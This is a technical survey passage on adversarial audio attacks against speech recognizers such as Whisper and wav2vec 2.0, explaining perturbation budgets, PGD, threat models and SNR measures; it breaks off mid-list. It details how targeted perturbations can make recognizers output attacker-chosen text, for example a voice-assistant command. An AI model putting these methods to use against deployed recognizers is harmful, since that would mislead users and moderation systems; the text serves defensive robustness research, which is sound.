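# Perturbation budgets and threat models for training robust speech recognizers

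## Speech recognizers, adversarial audio and the idea of a perturbation budget

Automatic speech recognition converts recorded speech into text, and dictation, video captions and voice assistants depend on it. Modern recognizers are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic with millions or billions of adjustable numbers (the weights), which developers set by training the network on recordings paired with transcripts. Someone who can work out how the network responds to tiny changes in its input can add a faint sound to a recording so that the recognizer outputs the wrong words, while a person still hears the original sentence. The altered recording is called an adversarial example, and the added sound is called the perturbation. If x is the clean recording and δ is the perturbation, the recognizer receives x + δ.

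The usual defence is adversarial training, in which developers compute harmful perturbations during training and adjust the weights until the network transcribes the altered recordings correctly. They cannot do this for every possible sound, because a loud enough δ drowns the speech or replaces it with other speech, and transcribing the new sound is then not a mistake. A rule is therefore needed for which perturbations count. This rule is called the perturbation budget, and it is usually a limit on size.

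### From waveform to transcript

A digital recording is a list of numbers called samples. Speech recognizers commonly take 16,000 samples a second, so a ten-second clip has 160,000, and an attacker who has the file can adjust each one separately. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018), which presented an early and influential attack on a neural recognizer, used 16-bit samples, which are whole numbers between −32,768 and 32,767.

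Many recognizers begin by condensing the list of audio samples. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2022) describes how Whisper, OpenAI's family of openly released recognizers, does this. Every 10 milliseconds, Whisper starts a new 25-millisecond window (400 samples) and computes its energy in 80 frequency bands on a logarithmic scale. The bands follow the mel scale, which spaces frequencies roughly as listeners judge pitch. The resulting log-mel spectrogram has 100 frames a second. Two small convolution layers reduce this to 50, and a large network called the encoder then turns each frame into a vector that also carries information about the rest of the clip. Other recognizers, such as Meta's wav2vec 2.0 and MMS, skip the spectrogram and use a convolutional network to learn features from the raw samples.

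Both designs are differentiable at every step, so an attacker can use gradients to find, for each of the 160,000 samples, the direction in which a small change would make the transcript worse. Carlini and Wagner computed these gradients through the spectrogram stage, which had been difficult in earlier work.

The encoder's output must be converted to text, but it has far more frames than the text has letters. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) assigns each frame a probability for every character and for a special blank symbol. To turn a frame-by-frame string into a transcript, CTC merges adjacent repeated characters and then deletes the blanks. With "_" for the blank, the string "a a b _ _ b" becomes "abb"; without the blanks, the two b's would have merged. Many frame-by-frame strings can produce the same transcript, and the transcript's probability is the sum of theirs. Training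 minimizes a loss equal to the negative logarithm of the correct transcript's probability. To read out text, a program can take the most likely symbol in each frame (greedy decoding) or track several candidates at once (beam search).

Attention decoding, which Whisper uses, produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. In the notation of *Improving Rare-Word Recognition of Whisper in Zero-Shot Settings* (2025), the probability of the next token is

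$$p_i = P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, h, c),$$

where h is the encoder's output, c a short prompt that fixes such things as language and task, and $y_{<i}$ all the tokens produced so far. The loss is the cross-entropy, which is large when the correct tokens have low probability. Because each token depends on the earlier ones, an early mistake can change everything after it. CTC has no such feedback, and its output cannot have more characters than there are frames.

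### Word error rate

The standard measure of a recognizer's mistakes is the word error rate (WER). It counts the substitutions S, deletions D and insertions I that separate the output from a reference transcript of N words:

$$\mathrm{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}.$$

Suppose a speaker says "turn the kitchen lights off" and the recognizer outputs "turn kitchen light off now". One word is missing, one is wrong and one is extra, so the WER is 3/5, or 60%.

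WER can exceed 100% because insertions have no upper limit. *TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks on recognizers that organizations adapt from public models, gives a Polish example in which a CTC model transcribed a three-word sentence as "z biory ble o bfte". That is three substitutions and two insertions against three reference words, a WER of 167%. In a Portuguese example from the same study, the speaker says that the train reached the station ten minutes late, and Whisper, under attack, outputs a subtitle credit and a message thanking the audience for watching. All ten reference words are lost, but the WER is only 100%. A reader would spot the Polish failure at once but might never suspect the Portuguese one, so WER alone is a poor guide to the harm an attack does.

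Word error rate (WER) also counts harmless differences in spelling and format as errors. Radford and colleagues found that standardizing the text before counting lowered WER by up to half on several datasets. Error rates from papers that standardize text differently are therefore only roughly comparable.

### Any wrong transcript, or a chosen one

An untargeted attack succeeds when the recognizer gets the words wrong, while a targeted attack must produce a transcript the attacker chose in advance. Carlini and Wagner took 100 short clips, picked ten random wrong phrases for each, and made DeepSpeech, a CTC recognizer, output every phrase exactly. They could also make it output nothing, which hides speech from the recognizer.

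They saw little value in untargeted attacks, reasoning that turning "test sentence" into "test sentense" helps nobody. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) took the same view in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*. Later results make this view hard to maintain. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, ran untargeted attacks on Whisper with 75 clips of read English and pushed the smallest English-only model to a word error rate (WER) of 115%, which is far worse than a few misspellings. Nafez and colleagues measured a WER of 128% on Polish for the newer Whisper Large V3 Turbo, against 13.4% on clean recordings. They also point out that an attacker may only want to make speech unreadable, for instance to get past content moderation or keyword search.

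Targeted attacks take more computation than untargeted ones. On one GPU, Olivier and Raj needed about two minutes per clip for the untargeted attack on Whisper's medium model and about 25 minutes for the targeted one, which was meant to make the model transcribe the clip as "OK Google, browse to evil.com". The targeted attack worked on 53% to 100% of clips, depending on the model, but these percentages are rough because the researchers tested only 17 clips per model.

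Papers on targeted attacks sometimes compute WER against the attacker's target sentence. Qin and colleagues do this, so a WER of 0% in their results means that the attack succeeded completely.

Olivier and Raj also compared their adversarial perturbations with ordinary noise. White noise with as much energy as the speech gave Whisper's medium English model a WER of 40.3%, while an adversarial perturbation with one ten-thousandth of that energy gave 39.3%. Whisper tolerates noise because its training set was very large and varied, but that tolerance did not extend to adversarial perturbations, which is why researchers are interested in training on them.

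### Adversarial training as a minimum over a maximum

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its usual mathematical form. They worked on image classifiers, but nothing in the formula is specific to images:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

Here θ stands for the weights, y for the correct transcript, L for the loss and S for the set of allowed perturbations. In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the δ in S that makes the loss largest for a given recording and set of weights. In the outer minimization, the developer looks for weights that keep this worst-case loss small on average over recordings. When training starts from an already trained model, the procedure is called adversarial fine-tuning.

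The perturbation budget is the set S, which Mądry and colleagues describe as formalizing the "manipulative power of the adversary". If the worst loss over S is small, no perturbation in S can fool the network, but this implies nothing about perturbations outside S.

This guarantee does not fully carry over to practice, for two reasons. First, L is a stand-in for WER, which counts whole words and has no useful gradient, so attackers and developers work with the CTC loss or the cross-entropy and measure WER afterwards. Second, nobody computes the maximum exactly. Mądry and colleagues restarted their search from 100,000 random points around each of a few images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients would not do much better. This evidence is good for small images but much weaker for recognizers that output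 whole sentences.

### One step of projected gradient descent

Their search method, projected gradient descent (PGD), is also the standard one for audio. It repeats a single update:

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_S\big(\delta + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{\delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y))\big).$$

The simplest budget is an L-infinity bound, under which no sample may change by more than ε. For samples between −1 and 1, ε = 0.005, one of the bounds that Olivier and Raj used, is about 164 units out of 32,768 on the 16-bit scale. With a step size α of a quarter of ε, as in the training runs of Nafez and colleagues, α is 0.00125.

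1. Run the recognizer on x + δ, compute the loss, and work backwards to its gradient, which has one entry per sample.
2. Keep only the sign of each entry. Where it is positive, add 0.00125 to that sample of δ; where it is negative, subtract 0.00125. A sample whose perturbation stood at 0.0010 and whose gradient is positive moves to 0.00225. Another, at 0.0045, moves to 0.00575.
3. Project back onto the allowed set, the operation written $\Pi_S$. The value 0.00225 lies within the bound and stays. The value 0.00575 does not, and becomes 0.005.

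Nafez and colleagues repeat this 10 times for each training perturbation and 50 times when testing, with a momentum term that carries over part of the previous direction.

The budget is applied only at step 3. If it limits the total energy of δ, the projection shrinks all the samples by a common factor instead of clipping them one by one. Some budgets have no convenient projection. Qin and colleagues wanted to keep δ below the level at which the speech hides it from a listener, so they added a penalty to the loss for any part of δ above that level. The penalty discourages violations without ruling them out, so δ can end up outside S.

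### The four parts of a threat model

A threat model is the full set of assumptions about an attacker, and it has four parts: what the attacker wants (the goal), what the attacker can find out about the recognizer (knowledge), which perturbations are allowed (the budget), and how the sound gets to the recognizer (the path). Most of the attack papers above specify all four, but they make different choices.

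| Study | Goal | Knowledge | Budget | Path |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carlini and Wagner | A chosen phrase | Full access to the model | Peak level of δ relative to the recording | File goes straight in |
| Qin and colleagues | A chosen sentence | Full access, and the kinds of room to expect | What the ear can hear | Straight in, or through simulated rooms |
| Olivier and Raj | Any wrong transcript, or a chosen one | Full access | Energy of δ, or its largest sample | Straight in |
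| Nafez and colleagues | Any wrong transcript | A public relative of the model, a copy, or the model itself | Energy of δ relative to the speech | Straight in |

Each part has its own place in the mathematics. Qin and colleagues average the loss over random rooms, and Nafez and colleagues compute it on a model other than the one under attack. Put together, the attacker's problem reads

$$\delta^{*} = \arg\max_{\delta \in S}\; \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[L(\theta', t(x+\delta), y)\big],$$

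where t is whatever happens to the sound on its way and θ′ the weights of the model that the attacker can examine. For a targeted attack, replace y with the chosen transcript and look for the minimum. If the file goes straight in and θ′ = θ, this is the inner maximum of adversarial training again.

Changing any one of these can make a robust recognizer fail, even if its weights stay the same. Nafez and colleagues trained a Whisper Medium model on about 30 hours of Polish with their own defence and got a WER of 12.0% on clean recordings. They then attacked it three times with the same goal, budget and path. Perturbations computed on the public Whisper Medium raised the WER to 24.2%. When the attacker first trained a copy by the same recipe on other Polish speech, the WER rose to 44.1%, and with access to the model itself, it rose to 57.5%. These are single training runs without error bars,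 but the gaps of 20 and 13 points are wide. The search method mattered much less. Eight methods, run on public Whisper under the same budget, gave WERs between 22.5% and 26.0%. So a claim that this recognizer withstands attacks at a given noise level is fair if the attacker has only the public model, but badly misleading if the attacker has full access.

The path can matter even more. Qin and colleagues built 1,000 targeted examples against Lingvo, a Google recognizer, and all of them worked when the file went straight in. In simulated rooms the success rate of such examples was 0%. (In this literature a "robust" adversarial example is one that survives playback, whereas a robust model is one that resists attack.)

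An attacker can also use audio outside S. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) describes an attack that changes features of the speech and then rebuilds a waveform from them, instead of adding a small δ to the samples as the usual methods do. The paper argues that adversarial training on waveform-bounded perturbations is poorly matched to such audio, as the min-max formula would lead one to expect.

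Threat models for speech recognizers limit attacks in four common ways. The first caps the size of the perturbation, and the second allows any size as long as the speech keeps listeners from hearing it. The third counts only perturbations that still work after a loudspeaker plays them in a room, and the fourth restricts what the attacker knows about the recognizer.

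## Limits on amplitude and signal-to-noise ratio

Most attacks on speech recognizers limit the perturbation with a single number, either the maximum change to any sample or the ratio, in decibels, between the recording and the perturbation. Researchers who use these limits know that they are crude. Carlini and Wagner acknowledged that their decibel figure "may not be a perfect measure of distortion" but argued that people will not hear a perturbation that is small enough. They were following researchers on images, who had mostly settled on limits of this kind.

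The attraction is largely practical. Under a numerical limit, the projection step of PGD takes one line of arithmetic and has an exact answer. For a cap ε on each sample, and for a cap r on the L2 norm $\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, the projections are

$$\Pi_\infty(\delta)_i = \max(-\varepsilon, \min(\varepsilon, \delta_i)), \qquad \Pi_2(\delta) = \delta \cdot \min\!\Big(1, \frac{r}{\|\delta\|_2}\Big).$$

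Limits on amplitude and signal-to-noise ratio don't require a model of hearing or a simulated room, and applying them takes very little computation compared with computing a gradient. They are also easy to reproduce, because another researcher with the same recordings and the same limit can search exactly the same set of perturbations. Anyone who finds a more harmful perturbation in that set has disproved the original claim of robustness.

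A WER measured under PGD is only a lower bound on the damage that a budget allows, because the budget defines the set of allowed perturbations exactly but PGD searches that set imperfectly. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained a network to attack speech in real time. The network uses the start of a sentence and a language model's guess at the next words to produce a three-second perturbation for speech that has yet to arrive. Under a 20 dB limit, and after one second of speech, it raised the WER of a wav2vec 2.0 recognizer from 2.1% to 35.6%. PGD reached only 17.0% with the same limit and the whole recording, although the network's perturbations were in the set PGD was searching.

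A common scale also lets researchers compare attacks with ordinary noise. *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models* (Arcos-Holzinger, Erfani and colleagues, 2026) measures how adversarial perturbations, babble and a competing talker change the internal representations of two speech models when all three are set to the same target signal-to-noise ratios, between 0 and 40 dB. When the added sound was quietest, ordinary noise left the representations close to those of clean speech, while adversarial perturbations still disturbed the early layers. Without matched levels, a difference in loudness could have explained this result.

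### Measures based on the largest sample

In symbols, the L-infinity bound is

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon.$$

An amplitude cap is ambiguous without its scale, since a cap of 0.001 for samples between −1 and 1 is about 33 on the 16-bit scale.

A fixed ε also ignores how loud the recording is. If someone records the same sentence at half the volume, the same ε sits 6 dB closer to the speech. Carlini and Wagner avoided this by measuring the perturbation against the recording's own loudest sample, which gives peak-relative decibels:

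$$\mathrm{dB}_x(\delta) = 20\log_{10}\frac{\max_i|\delta_i|}{\max_i|x_i|}.$$

The level of a perturbation δ relative to a recording x, in decibels, is negative when δ is quieter than the speech, and −31 dB means that the largest sample of δ is 2.8% of the largest sample of x. Carlini and Wagner's formula omits the absolute values, so read literally it ignores every negative sample. *Detecting Audio Attacks on ASR Systems with Dropout Uncertainty* (2020) restores them. That paper also redefines the threshold τ as a positive number of decibels below the recording, so lowering τ would loosen the limit, but it still describes the attack as lowering τ to tighten it. Anyone who reimplements the attack has to check the sign convention for τ.

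Carlini and Wagner's targeted attacks needed perturbations averaging −31 dB, with a 95% interval from −15 to −45 dB. A second loss function lowered the average to −38 dB, but its results hold only against greedy decoding. Starting from classical music instead of speech required −20 dB, and encoding 50 characters a second, DeepSpeech's maximum, required −18 dB. The attack began with a loose cap, tightened it after each success and stopped when it could find no further solution, so these figures summarize the smallest perturbation that the search found for each clip. A developer has to set a training budget in advance, and because a 30 dB spread is a factor of about 32 in amplitude, a single cap will be loose for some clips and tight for others.

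Some papers report the same quantity with the sign reversed and call it a signal-to-noise ratio. Biolková and Nguyen (2022), in *Neural Predictor for Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition*, define

$$\text{“SNR”}(\delta) = 20\log_{10}\frac{\|x\|_\infty}{\|\delta\|_\infty}.$$

The attack uses only the recognizer's transcripts. After 5,000 queries per clip, its perturbations had an average L-infinity size of 0.028 on the ±1 scale, which the paper reports as an SNR of 29.4 dB. The formula for this SNR compares two single samples, although the name suggests a comparison of energies.

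### Measures based on energy

The usual signal-to-noise ratio takes in every sample:

$$\mathrm{SNR}(x,\delta) = 20\log_{10}\frac{\|x\|_2}{\|\delta\|_2} = 20\log_{10}\frac{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}{\mathrm{RMS}(\delta)}, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(x) = \frac{\|x\|_2}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

Here n is the number of samples, and the RMS (root mean square) is a kind of average of the samples' magnitudes. Olivier and Raj (2021) point out in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* that the L2 norm of a perturbation grows with the length of the clip. The SNR does not, because the recording's L2 norm grows at the same rate.

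Xie and colleagues chose the SNR on the ground that the ear responds to energy and not to individual samples, so that norm bounds track audibility poorly. The argument works against L-infinity bounds. It does not work against norm bounds in general, because an SNR limit is one. Requiring an SNR of at least S is the same as requiring

$$\|\delta\|_2 \le \|x\|_2 \cdot 10^{-S/20},$$

and Xie and colleagues use exactly this L2 radius when they run PGD. What they gain over a fixed norm bound is a limit that follows the loudness of the recording.

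Segmental SNR divides the clip into M short stretches, computes the ratio in each and averages the results:

$$\mathrm{SegSNR} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} 10\log_{10}\frac{\sum_{i\in m}x_i^2}{\sum_{i\in m}\delta_i^2}.$$

Segmental signal-to-noise ratio, which averages the ratios in decibels over short stretches of a clip, is useful for describing a perturbation but is a bad budget as it stands. If δ is zero throughout one stretch, the ratio there is infinite, which makes the average infinite and leaves the perturbation unlimited in the rest of the clip. Implementations therefore cap the value that any one stretch can contribute, commonly at 35 dB.

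Peak-based and energy-based figures differ by an amount that depends on the shapes of the two sounds. Let P be the peak-based figure, which is 31 for a perturbation at −31 dB peak-relative. Let C be a signal's crest factor, the ratio of its peak to its RMS in decibels. Then

$$\mathrm{SNR} = P - C_x + C_\delta.$$

Speech has a high crest factor because it has a few loud moments among many quiet ones. A perturbation that stays at full amplitude has a crest factor of 0 dB, so the SNR can be far lower than the ratio of the speech's peak amplitude to the perturbation's.

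Some papers confuse peak-relative levels with SNR. Olivier and Raj (2021) write that Carlini and Wagner reported SNRs between 30 and 40 dB, but the original figures compare peak amplitudes. Xie and colleagues say their 20 dB limit follows Carlini and Wagner's measure, but theirs is a limit on energy. Carlini and Wagner's figures can't be converted exactly to SNRs without the audio, because their paper doesn't give the perturbations' crest factors.

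### From a decibel target to a cap on each sample

Many researchers want an SNR target but prefer to search with an L-infinity bound, so they need an ε that keeps the SNR above S. The derivation takes two steps. If no sample of δ exceeds ε, then the sum of the n squared samples is at most nε², so $\|\delta\|_2 \le \sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$. Putting this into the definition gives

$$\mathrm{SNR}(x,\delta) \ge 20\log_{10}\frac{\|x\|_2}{\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon} = 20\log_{10}\frac{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}{\varepsilon}.$$

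The right-hand side equals S when

$$\varepsilon = \mathrm{RMS}(x)\cdot 10^{-S/20}.$$

Every perturbation under this cap has an SNR of at least S, and the SNR is exactly S only if every sample of the perturbation is +ε or −ε. Nafez and colleagues use this rule with S = 27, setting ε to the square root of the mean signal power divided by $10^{27/10}$. They state their budget as an energy ratio but cap the amplitude of each perturbation sample.

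Olivier and Raj's 2021 paper prints the bound as $\varepsilon = \|x\|_2/\mathrm{SNR}$. The paper has just defined SNR in decibels, but the formula needs the plain ratio $10^{S/20}$. Even with that substitution, the formula gives the radius of an L2 ball, while the paper applies it as a limit on single samples, which requires a further factor of √n in the denominator. For a ten-second clip √n is 400, so the limit comes out 400 times too large. At 27 dB, such a clip with an RMS of 0.05 would get an ε of 0.89 on a scale that ends at 1, enough to replace the speech entirely. This is almost certainly a slip in the text and not in the experiments; the update rule printed just above it also lacks its gradient sign. A training budget computed from the printed formula would still be unusable.

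The same √n limits the proofs that numerical budgets make possible. Olivier and Raj adapted randomized smoothing, a defence that adds Gaussian noise to the input several times and takes a vote among the transcripts. Its proof relies on the noise's standard deviation σ being much larger than $\|\delta\|_2$, which makes the noisy clean recording and the noisy altered one almost indistinguishable to any recognizer. But σ describes the noise in a single sample, while $\|\delta\|_2$ combines the perturbation across all samples. For a ten-second clip with an RMS of 0.05, $\|x\|_2$ is 20, and σ = 0.02 exceeds $\|\delta\|_2$ only when the SNR is above 60 dB. In practice the defence helps at much lower SNRs, which this argument does not explain. When Olivier and Raj tried it on Whisper's base model with σ = 0.02, WER under a 35 dB attack fell from 90.3% to 35.6%, while WER on clean speech rose from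 3.4% to 9.6%.

Researchers should also say whether S is a floor or an exact value, because how much of the cap an attack uses depends on its steps. *Interpretable Spectrum Transformation Attacks to Speaker Recognition* (Yao, Luo and Zhang, 2023) describes the fast gradient sign method, which moves every sample by ε in one step and so gives an SNR of exactly S. It also describes an iterative version that takes T steps of ε/T. In that version, a sample reaches the limit only if its gradient never changes sign, and the final SNR is higher than S. With the ten steps of ε/4 that Nafez and colleagues use in training, a sample can reach the limit in four steps and has enough steps left to return to it after a reversal.

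The stated SNR of ordinary noise can also differ from its actual SNR. Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues rescaled babble and competing speech to match each target SNR exactly, and scaled up finished adversarial perturbations to use the entire budget. Their Gaussian noise had a fixed σ of 0.01, and they scaled it down only when it was too loud for the target. On a clip with an RMS of 0.05, that noise has an SNR of 14 dB before any scaling. The 0 dB and 10 dB conditions would therefore contain the same Gaussian noise at 14 dB, while the babble would be at 0 dB and 10 dB.

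### One clip under every measure

A ten-second clip with an RMS of 0.05 and a peak of 0.5 has a crest factor of 20 dB. If pauses fill a quarter of the clip, with faint background noise at an RMS of 0.0005, the speech in the other three quarters has an RMS of about 0.0577.

For a clip with an RMS amplitude of 0.05 and a peak of 0.5, a 27 dB signal-to-noise target gives ε = 0.05 × $10^{-27/20}$ = 0.00223. A flat perturbation, with every sample at ±ε, uses up this budget. A flat perturbation at −31 dB relative to the peak, the average for Carlini and Wagner's attacks, has samples of magnitude 0.5 × $10^{-31/20}$ = 0.0141, about 6.3 times as large.

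| Measure | Flat perturbation at 27 dB SNR | Flat perturbation at −31 dB peak-relative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest sample, ±1 scale | 0.00223 | 0.0141 |
| Largest sample, 16-bit scale | 73 | 462 |
| Peak-relative decibels | −47 dB | −31 dB |
| Peak-based "SNR" | 47 dB | 31 dB |
| Energy SNR | 27 dB | 11 dB |
| Segmental SNR | 17.9 dB | 1.9 dB |

The −31 dB figure is peak-relative and the 27 dB figure is an SNR, so they cannot be compared directly. If the −31 dB perturbation is flat, it is 16 dB louder than the 27 dB one on this clip, although the larger number makes it look quieter. Carlini and Wagner's perturbations were probably not flat, since their attack also minimizes the total energy of δ. With a crest factor of 12 dB, a perturbation at −31 dB peak-relative would have an SNR of 23 dB on this clip.

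### Bursts and hiss

At the same S, an L-infinity box with $\varepsilon = \mathrm{RMS}(x)\cdot 10^{-S/20}$ fits inside the L2 ball and touches its surface only at the corners, but the ball is much larger. On the example clip, the ball's radius at 27 dB is 0.893, so an attacker can put the entire perturbation on one sample and produce a click of nearly full amplitude, 400 times ε.

The two search methods also push δ in different directions. L-infinity PGD keeps only the gradient's signs, so it moves a sample that barely affects the recognizer as far as one that affects it strongly. L2 PGD, as Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues run it, adds the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, so samples with larger gradients move more and the perturbation's energy is concentrated where the recognizer is most sensitive.

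Suppose the attacker puts all the energy into a tenth of a second, or 1,600 samples. The amplitude there can be 0.893/40 = 0.0223, ten times ε. The SNR over that tenth of a second is only 8 dB, while the SNR over the whole clip is still 27 dB.

An L-infinity bound rules this out. What it allows instead is a constant hiss, which matters most where the recording is quiet. In the pauses of the example clip, a flat perturbation at the 27 dB cap has a local SNR of

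$$20\log_{10}\frac{0.0005}{0.00223} = -13\ \text{dB},$$

so it carries 20 times the energy of the background noise. Under the speech, the same hiss is at 28 dB. The overall figure hides the difference because nearly all of the clip's energy comes from the speech.

Segmental SNR drops to 17.9 dB for the hiss but barely changes for the burst. If each stretch's SNR is capped at 35 dB, a clip that is untouched except for a tenth of a second at 8 dB averages 34.7 dB. A limit that excludes both would have to apply to the worst stretch instead of the average. Such a limit still has an exact projection, since one can shrink each stretch of δ separately, but the budget depends on how long the stretches are.

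Because the box lies inside the ball, the strongest L2 attack at a given SNR must do at least as much damage as the strongest L-infinity attack. Published attacks do not always follow this order. Olivier and Raj ran both kinds of attack on nine Whisper models and one other recognizer. They report an average SNR of 49 dB for the L-infinity attack with ε = 0.0015, which puts its perturbations well inside the 40 dB ball. It still produced a higher WER than the L2 attack at 40 dB on all ten models. On Whisper's medium English-only model, its WER was 51.4%, about 12 points higher than the L2 attack's.

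Either the L2 search stopped well short of the maximum, or 49 dB is not the energy SNR of those perturbations. The arithmetic gives some support to the second explanation. If a perturbation fills the box, an SNR of 49 dB at ε = 0.0015 requires a recording with an RMS of about 0.42, and the paper's other setting, 38 dB at ε = 0.005, requires about 0.40. Both are about eight times the RMS of the example clip, which is hard to believe for read speech, but they would be ordinary peak values. The paper defines SNR by energy, so it is a guess that the figures use peak amplitude instead, and perturbations that fill only a small part of the box would also explain them. If the guess is right, a perturbation that fills the box at ε = 0.0015 has an SNR of about 30 dB on a clip with an RMS of 0.05, and the L-infinity attack did better than the L2 attack because its perturbations were louder.

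### The same target on different recordings

Fixing one measure of a perturbation's size leaves the others free to vary. Xie and colleagues held their attack to an SNR of 20 dB on two collections of English speech, LibriSpeech, which contains read audiobooks, and Common Voice, which volunteers record on their own equipment. The measured SNR was within a tenth of a decibel of the target on average for both. The perturbation's peak, its largest sample, averaged 0.034 on LibriSpeech and 0.044 on Common Voice, with a standard deviation of 0.035 on Common Voice. A second attack network, trained on Common Voice, produced average peaks of 0.049 and 0.063 on the two collections at the same 20 dB.

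An L-infinity cap of 0.05 on the ±1 scale would have allowed a typical perturbation from one network and rejected a typical perturbation from the other, even though both had the same SNR. To compare an earlier real-time attack with their own, Xie and colleagues had to replace its L-infinity limit with their SNR limit. The earlier attack did poorly, and it is hard to say how much of that came from the change of budget.

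The SNR also depends on the stretch of audio over which it is measured. Xie and colleagues measure it over the three seconds they perturb. Over a whole ten-second clip of even loudness, the same perturbation would have an SNR of about 25 dB.

Any limit relative to the recording, unlike a fixed ε, assumes that the attacker knows how loud the recording is. This is easy to measure from a file, but with live speech the attacker has to set the volume before the words arrive. Xie and colleagues tested the effect of this by estimating the loudness from the preceding speech in 1,263 clips. The estimate shifted the SNR by 1.3 dB at the median and by 3.4 dB at the 90th percentile. Their reported experiments used the exact loudness.

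### Limits on the spectrogram

All of these limits apply to the waveform. A developer can also limit changes to the features that the recognizer computes from the waveform, for instance by letting each cell of a log-mel spectrogram (one frequency band in one frame) change by up to ε. The projection is the same clipping operation, but the allowed set contains spectrograms that no sound can produce.

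An attacker who changes spectrogram cells one by one can create a spectrogram that no waveform produces. Whisper's 400-sample windows start 160 samples apart, so the frames just before and after any given frame together cover all of its samples. If both neighbours are completely silent, the frame between them must be silent too, but an attacker who changes cells directly can turn up the middle frame alone. In less extreme cases the cells are still linked, because each sample feeds two or three frames and changing it usually affects many frequency bands. Before merging frequencies into mel bands, Whisper computes 201 values per frame, or 20,100 a second, from only 16,000 samples, so most combinations of independent changes to these values match no waveform. The 80 mel bands reduce the count to 8,000 a second, which leaves a waveform attacker more freedom. Small changes to single mel cells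 may then be possible, but they would require a large δ in the samples.

Training against independent cell changes is therefore partly spent on inputs that an attacker could supply only by tampering with the software between the front end and the network. One remedy is to make the cells change together. Dettmer, Bosman and colleagues, in *Audio Classification Models Are Vulnerable to Filter Perturbations*, do this for networks that label sounds instead of transcribing them. Their attacker chooses one gain per mel band and holds it constant for the whole clip, which approximates a different microphone or room. The budget keeps each gain between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. The attacker controls only 64 numbers for one network and 128 for the other, yet accuracy fell sharply on environmental sounds, spoken keywords and musical notes. Gradient search beat random search significantly in five of the six combinations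 of network and dataset.

An ε on gains is very different from an ε on samples. If the bands hold amplitudes, ε = 0.5 lets a band drop by 6 dB but rise by only 3.5 dB. At ε = 1 the attacker can set every gain to zero and erase the sound, after which a wrong label is no longer a mistake. Dettmer and colleagues note that neither search found this solution reliably. Some harmless changes are large by the waveform measures. Turning a clip down by 10% gives δ = −0.1x, a perturbation at 20 dB SNR, and a 27 dB limit forbids any volume change greater than about 4.5%. Delaying a 500 Hz tone by one sample (1/16,000 s) gives a perturbation at 14 dB. Dettmer and colleagues suggest bounding filters by SNR in future work, but a limit as strict as 27 dB would allow a filter attacker only very small changes.

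Because log-mel features are logarithmic in energy, a flat perturbation changes them most where the recording is quiet. On the example clip, one at the 27 dB cap raises the energy of the pauses by 13 dB but changes the energy of the speech by at most a third of a decibel. A cap of 1 dB on every log-mel cell instead limits the change to roughly 12% of the local amplitude, so the perturbation must be quiet where the recording is quiet, and the hiss disappears. This is an advantage of feature limits over a plain cap on samples.

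Limits set on a spectrogram apply only to recognizers that use that front end. Xie and colleagues point out that a perturbation can look small in one representation and stand out in another, and wav2vec 2.0 has no spectrogram on which to set a limit. A cap on waveform samples means the same thing for every recognizer that accepts audio. Researchers can also search for a perturbation in one representation and limit it in another, as Yao and colleagues do in their attacks on speaker identification systems. They adjust the energy of frequency bands to find a perturbation that will fool other models, but they still limit it with a norm bound on the waveform.

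## Limits set by what the ear can hear

An attacker who alters a recording usually wants nobody to notice, but a cap on amplitude or energy only roughly reflects what listeners can hear. The hiss that a 27 dB limit allows is faint under speech but obvious in a pause. Perceptual budgets instead use masking, the effect in which a loud sound hides quieter sounds close to it in frequency. MP3 encoders save space by discarding these hidden sounds. A perceptual budget lets the attacker put a perturbation where the recording will hide it.

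Whether people hear a change to a recording depends on its frequency and the sounds around it, as well as its loudness. Szurley and Kolter (2019), in *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks*, note that people can detect sounds between 2 and 5 kHz at −5 dB SPL (sound pressure level, on which 0 dB is roughly the faintest audible tone). Next to a strong vowel, the same sound would have to be far louder to be heard. A single limit on perturbation size for the whole clip therefore rules out some large changes that nobody would hear and allows some small ones that people would notice.

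In *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023) attacked 50 clips of read English in two ways, first keeping the perturbation's energy small and then keeping the perturbation below the threshold predicted by a model of masking. The masked perturbations were much louder, with an average SNR of 7.1 dB against 22.7 dB, but 25 listeners judged 36% of the masked examples clean, compared with 14% of the others. They judged 82% of the original clips clean, so masking made the attack much harder to notice but not unnoticeable.

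If attackers will use any perturbation that listeners overlook, the set S in adversarial training should contain those perturbations. A recognizer trained only under a 20 dB limit may be vulnerable to a well-hidden attack at 7 dB.

### Computing the masking threshold

The masking threshold is the level, at each moment and frequency, below which the recording hides an added sound. Qin and colleagues compute it in five steps, using a simplified version of the psychoacoustic model in the MPEG audio standard.

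1. **Short-time Fourier transform.** They cut the recording into overlapping windows of 2,048 samples, one every 512 samples, fade the edges of each window and compute its spectrum. At 16,000 samples a second, a window lasts 128 milliseconds and the frequency bins are 7.8 Hz apart. This resolves frequency finely but time coarsely. Szurley and Kolter give 10 to 20 milliseconds as the usual frame length for speech.

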